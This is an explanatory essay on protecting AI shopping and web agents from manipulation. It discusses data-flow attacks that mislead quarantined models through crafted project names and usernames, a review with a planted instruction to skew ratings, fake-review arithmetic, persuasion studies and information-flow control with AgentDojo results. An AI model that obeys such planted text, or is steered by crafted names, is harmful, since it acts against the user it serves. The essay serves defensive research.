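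Nikolić and colleagues distinguish control-flow attacks, which change the agent's actions, from data-flow attacks, which feed false values into an otherwise unchanged plan. The cousin's review has much the same effect as a data-flow attack, but no model misread it, so there is no technical fault to fix.

A false value is often only a nuisance. Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could make the quarantined model return any permitted answer on GitLab. Most of the attacks just wasted the agent's effort, for example by reporting that an action had failed so that the agent repeated it or gave up. Two could do more serious damage by making the agent choose the wrong item from a list.

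### Acting on the wrong item

In one case, the user asks her agent to invite Marko as a guest to "dotfiles", the code repository where she keeps her personal configuration files. The agent receives a list of projects with placeholders instead of names. For each row in turn, it sends the quarantined model the question "Is this project name dotfiles?" and acts on the first yes. If a project called "malicious_repo" comes first and the quarantined model wrongly returns yes, the agent opens that project and invites Marko to it.

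The attacker has to anticipate the user's request and place a project above the real one in the list the agent will scan. Each question to the quarantined model covers a single element, so the attacker can mislead it only through the project's name. Inviting Marko to the wrong project does fairly little harm, but if the user had asked the agent to upload a private file, the same mistake could give the file to the attacker.

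In the other case, the user wants to add "stefan01" to her project as a developer. The agent types "stefan" into the member search, gets a list of masked usernames and asks whether the first one is stefan01. This time, an attacker who wants to be added as a developer instead has to register an account in advance, which means anticipating the request and guessing how much of the name the agent will type. The username must begin with those letters, follow the site's rules and still be long enough to mislead the quarantined model. Nikolić and colleagues give the example "stefan_i_am_the_right_person".

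Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. An agent that stops at the first match never reaches the real dotfiles repository. If it checks every row before acting, both the real repository and the attacker's will match, and the agent can stop and ask the user. The attacker can't prevent the real repository from matching, because the attacker's text isn't in the quarantined model's input when the model checks the real name.

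This only works if the real item is among the candidates. If the dotfiles repository is on the second page of the list and the agent checks just the first, the attacker's project will be the only match it finds. Legitimate duplicates also cause false alarms. On a marketplace, several sellers may offer the same silk bow tie under the same title, so an agent looking for "the Bowhaus silk bow tie" would often find several matches even without an attacker.

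For exact names, it may be simpler to have ordinary software compare the hidden username with "stefan01" and return yes or no. Instructions written into a username could not change how the software makes that comparison. A language model is needed only when the match depends on meaning, such as whether a listing is for a bow tie or a necktie.

### Reading reviews one at a time

The best-reviewed tie is the result of a comparison across many texts, so there is no single correct row to find. Here the separation between queries limits how much one reviewer can change. Suppose the quarantined model reads *n* reviews separately and gives each a rating, and *k* of those ratings are false. If *R* is the distance between the lowest and highest possible rating, each false rating differs from the true one by at most *R*. The sum can therefore be wrong by at most *kR*, and the average by at most

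*kR* / *n*

On a scale from one to five stars, *R* is 4. With 200 reviews, one false rating moves the average by at most 4/200, or 0.02 stars, and ten move it by at most 0.2. The same formula works for yes-or-no questions, where *R* is 1. If the agent checks whether each review says the clip came loose, ten false answers change the share of complaints by at most five percentage points.

If one model reads all 200 reviews together, a single review's influence has no such limit. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a review that praises a product and then contains an instruction to report all of that product's reviews as positive and all reviews of competing products as negative. If the model followed the instruction, it could turn an average of one star into five, however many honest reviews it had read.

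To limit how much one review can affect a summary of complaints, the agent can have the quarantined model sort each review separately into fixed categories, then use ordinary code to count them. The result might be "37 of 200 buyers mention the clip". A summary in the quarantined model's own words would be more pleasant to read, but nothing would limit how much one review could change it. Reading the reviews separately also takes more computation, since 200 reviews need at least 200 answers.

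The limit is useful only when many people have answered the same question. Usually only the seller states what fabric a tie is made of. With *n* and *k* both equal to 1, the possible error is the whole range of answers. A seller can cause such an error by describing polyester as silk, without attacking any model.

### When fake reviews are cheap

The formula limits how much each false review can affect the result, but not how many an attacker can post. Reading each review separately was meant to stop one review from controlling how the model interprets the others. An attacker who can open accounts freely can get around this by writing the other reviews too.

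Suppose one tie averages 4.6 stars and a rival's tie averages 4.5, each from 40 honest reviews. If the rival adds ten fake five-star reviews to its own tie, that tie's average rises to (40 × 4.5 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 4.6, equal to the first tie's, and an eleventh puts it ahead. Giving the first tie fake one-star reviews takes far fewer, because a one-star rating is much further from 4.6 than a five-star rating is from 4.5. Two would lower the first tie's average to about 4.43.

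The ratings of popular products are harder to manipulate. With 400 honest reviews for each tie, the rival would need 101 fake five-star reviews or 12 fake one-star reviews. Even 12 may be affordable if each costs less than the profit on a single tie. As *k* approaches *n*, the formula allows an error of nearly the whole rating scale, so it no longer gives a useful limit.

None of these reviews needs to contain a planted instruction. A detector would find nothing suspicious in their wording, and the quarantined model would answer correctly about each one. A marketplace can make fake reviews more expensive by accepting reviews only from accounts that have bought the item, but the agent's software can't impose that rule from outside the marketplace.

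### What sways a shopping agent

How much these small changes matter depends on how agents choose. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to study those choices. It showed eight products in two rows of four, with all the necessary information on one screen. The user's request was deliberately vague, such as finding a good stapler for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying positions, tags, prices, ratings and review counts. They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice to estimate the effect of each change separately.

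The table shows what would happen to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact figures are out of date. But they show how sensitive a capable agent can be to an extra tenth of a star, which is how much the ten fake reviews in the example above would add to the rating. Fake reviews also raise the review count, which had a separate effect. The researchers estimated that doubling the count offset a price increase of 17% to 37%, depending on the model.

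Position also affected which products the models chose. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effect persisted when they received a plain ranked list of product data without images, so it doesn't come from the way models read screenshots.

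At the same position on the page, the "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced a product's chances. Advertising could still help, because sellers usually pay for a better position, and a sponsored product in the top row could easily do better than an untagged one below it.

To test descriptions, Allouah and colleagues gave a second model a screenshot of the shop and the sales shares of all eight products, then asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. On average, the rewrite raised that product's share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had very large effects, including a gain of 23.6 points for a phone cover. They tried only one rewrite per product, but a seller could try several and keep the ones that worked.

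*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures persuasion in money. The researchers showed agents two closely matched products and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price step by step until the agent chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. The full study covers 113,472 trials, and the table gives some of the results for headphones, as a percentage of the price.

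| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, chosen by over 100,000 | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the sentence about 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 product. The content mattered, since a neutral sentence was worth only about 2%. On a coffee machine, a relevant expert's recommendation was worth about 22%, while one from audio experts was worth almost nothing.

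The sentences did influence Claude Sonnet, but its figures are low because it was so sensitive to price that a small increase was enough to outweigh them. When prices were equal, every model in the researchers' comparisons chose the expert-recommended product at least 75% of the time. If a marketplace lists twenty similar ties at about the same price, such a sentence might determine which one a model buys.

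The study mainly tested GPT-4o, which is now old, and used only six pairs of products in each of two categories. The researchers also caution that an agent can be influenced without being irrational. If 10,000 people really did choose the headphones, that is useful information, but the agent can't tell from the listing whether the claim is true.

Persuasion does not always leave the buyer worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two earlier experiments with 2,012 people, in which active persuasion in conversation made people much more likely to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. The experimenters found no significant decline in people's willingness to keep the book rather than take a dollar. That is one narrow measure of satisfaction, but it is a reason not to count every changed choice as harm.

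False claims are a clearer case. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with agents for restaurants or building contractors, then paid the business they chose. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

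Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strongest planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two open models. The better models had therefore learned to discount crude fakes, such as a restaurant description that opens with awards in capital letters. A dishonest review that reads like an ordinary customer's would be a harder test.

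All the models in this market had another weakness, unrelated to the text. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, often without waiting for a second. Stopping at the first acceptable offer is the same mistake as stopping at the first project that seems to be called dotfiles.

In a separate test with three identical businesses, the order of search results made little difference to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, though both had shown clear preferences in Allouah and colleagues' shop. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the number of options and whether the agent could ask questions before choosing, so a position effect measured in one shop may not carry over to another.

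Masking would remove some of these influences. If the agent can ask only which fabric the seller names, it never reads about the 10,000 happy customers. But the order of the results, the "Overall Pick" tag and the average rating usually come from the marketplace, so they would stay visible and be labeled as trusted. None of these three experiments tested an agent with masking.

### Letting the agent read, then restricting what it does

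The software could instead let the agent read the reviews and then limit its actions. Nikolić and colleagues mention, but didn't build, an "untrusted mode" of this kind, in which the agent sees the text it asked for but can't, for example, leave the page. Prismata's read-only rule similarly lets the agent read Eve's review but not click "Reply".

Information-flow control is a more systematic version that has long been used in computer security. The software labels every piece of data and copies those labels to anything a program derives from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a system called FIDES, where one label records whether the data is trusted and another lists who may read it.

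When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both, so trusted data combined with untrusted data becomes untrusted. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules. The agent may take an action with serious consequences, such as making a payment, only if it based that decision on trusted data. It may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the contents.

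These rules apply whether or not the agent recognises an attack. If the agent has read Eve's review, the software treats the agent's next decision as one Eve may have influenced, and blocks the payment.

Unfortunately, it also blocks the payment if Eve's review is harmless. The model chooses each action from its whole record of the task, and the software can't tell which sentence led to which decision. The record therefore takes the strictest label of anything in it:

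label of the record after a page = stricter of (label of the record before, label of the page)

Suppose the agent searches the marketplace, opens a product page with one review, adds the tie to the basket and goes to a checkout page that contains only the marketplace's own text. The search page may be trusted, but the review makes the product page untrusted. The record stays untrusted from then on, even when the agent reaches the trusted checkout page, so the agent no longer has permission to pay. Security researchers call this spread of labels taint.

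Taint is especially troublesome on mixed pages. Most marketplace pages contain something from a seller, a customer or an advertiser, so an agent that labelled each page as a whole would probably lose its important permissions on the first or second page of most shopping tasks.

Costa and colleagues measured how such rules affect task completion on AgentDojo, the set of tests in which agents call named functions. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the table shows the share of tasks they completed without an attack.

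| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent lost more than half of its banking tasks and over three quarters of its Slack tasks. Many banking tasks begin with a file that the agent has to read and act on, and reading it taints the record. The agent lost few travel tasks because the rules let it use many travel functions even after it had read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked.

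FIDES recovers some of the loss by keeping untrusted data out of the record. When a function returns text that would taint the record, the software stores the text under a name and shows the agent only the name. The agent can pass the text to another function without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. In the second case, the label includes the answer's type, so a rule can allow a yes or no from an untrusted source but block a sentence.

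This depends on the agent using the stored data skilfully, which GPT-4o often failed to do. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels that it didn't need and tainted its own record. Results improved with OpenAI's o1, for example from 41% to 68% in travel, and today's models would presumably do better. A web agent would also have to label the page correctly. AgentDojo's functions return separate fields, such as an email's subject and body, while a web page needs the kind of labelling that Nikolić and colleagues or Villa and Tan use.

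With the rules switched on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring reported a few, but the researchers checked these by hand and discounted them, partly because some had only altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. That is reasonable for a system designed to control actions, but a user who had asked for an accurate summary would count altered text as a failure. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person as planned.

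A stricter rule could require both the decision to send a message and its contents to be trusted. This would prevent the empty summary, but also every other summary of untrusted emails. For the bow tie, the equivalent rule would prohibit ordering a product chosen on the basis of reviews, which is what the user requested.

### Moderation, rules and confirmation

Villa and Tan have good reason to leave fake reviews to the site's moderators and the model's own judgement. The marketplace has records showing which accounts bought the tie, when they were opened and whether fifty of them posted from the same address. An agent that sees only the finished page has none of this evidence. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that a model's judgement can deal with clumsy fakes.

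Moderators look for false or abusive content, but a description can sway an agent without being either. The rewritten descriptions in Allouah and colleagues' shop were supposed to contain no invented features, so a moderator would have had no reason to remove them. Agents may also make manipulation more profitable than it is with human shoppers, who may not all respond to the same sentence. A sentence that works on a popular model may work on a large share of its users' agents.

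A model's judgement improves somewhat when the user states what she wants. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents responded much more strongly to price and less to the "Overall Pick" tag, although some position bias remained. Asking for "the cheapest silk tie with at least 100 reviews and an average above 4.5" gives the page less opportunity to sway the model than asking for a good tie.

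Other researchers add checks on the agent's actions. Nikolić and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES counter data-flow attacks by applying security rules to individual actions and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones. They suggest combining such rules with masking. On the marketplace, a rule could cap the price, allow only one order, or restrict delivery to the user's saved address. If a fake review then led the agent to the wrong tie, the user would lose at most the price of one tie, and might only have to return it.

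Confirmation works well against the attacks on GitLab. The user knows her repository is called dotfiles and her colleague is stefan01, so if the screen shows "malicious_repo" or a strange username, she can see the mistake at once. This assumes she reads the screen before approving the action, and people often don't.

A confirmation screen works less well when a shopper asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed tie. She doesn't know which tie that is, and a photo, a price and a "Buy" button give her no way to check the agent's choice. She could judge better if the screen also showed the figures behind the choice, such as how many reviewers said the tie stayed in place, how close the runner-up came, and how many of the reviews appeared in the past week.
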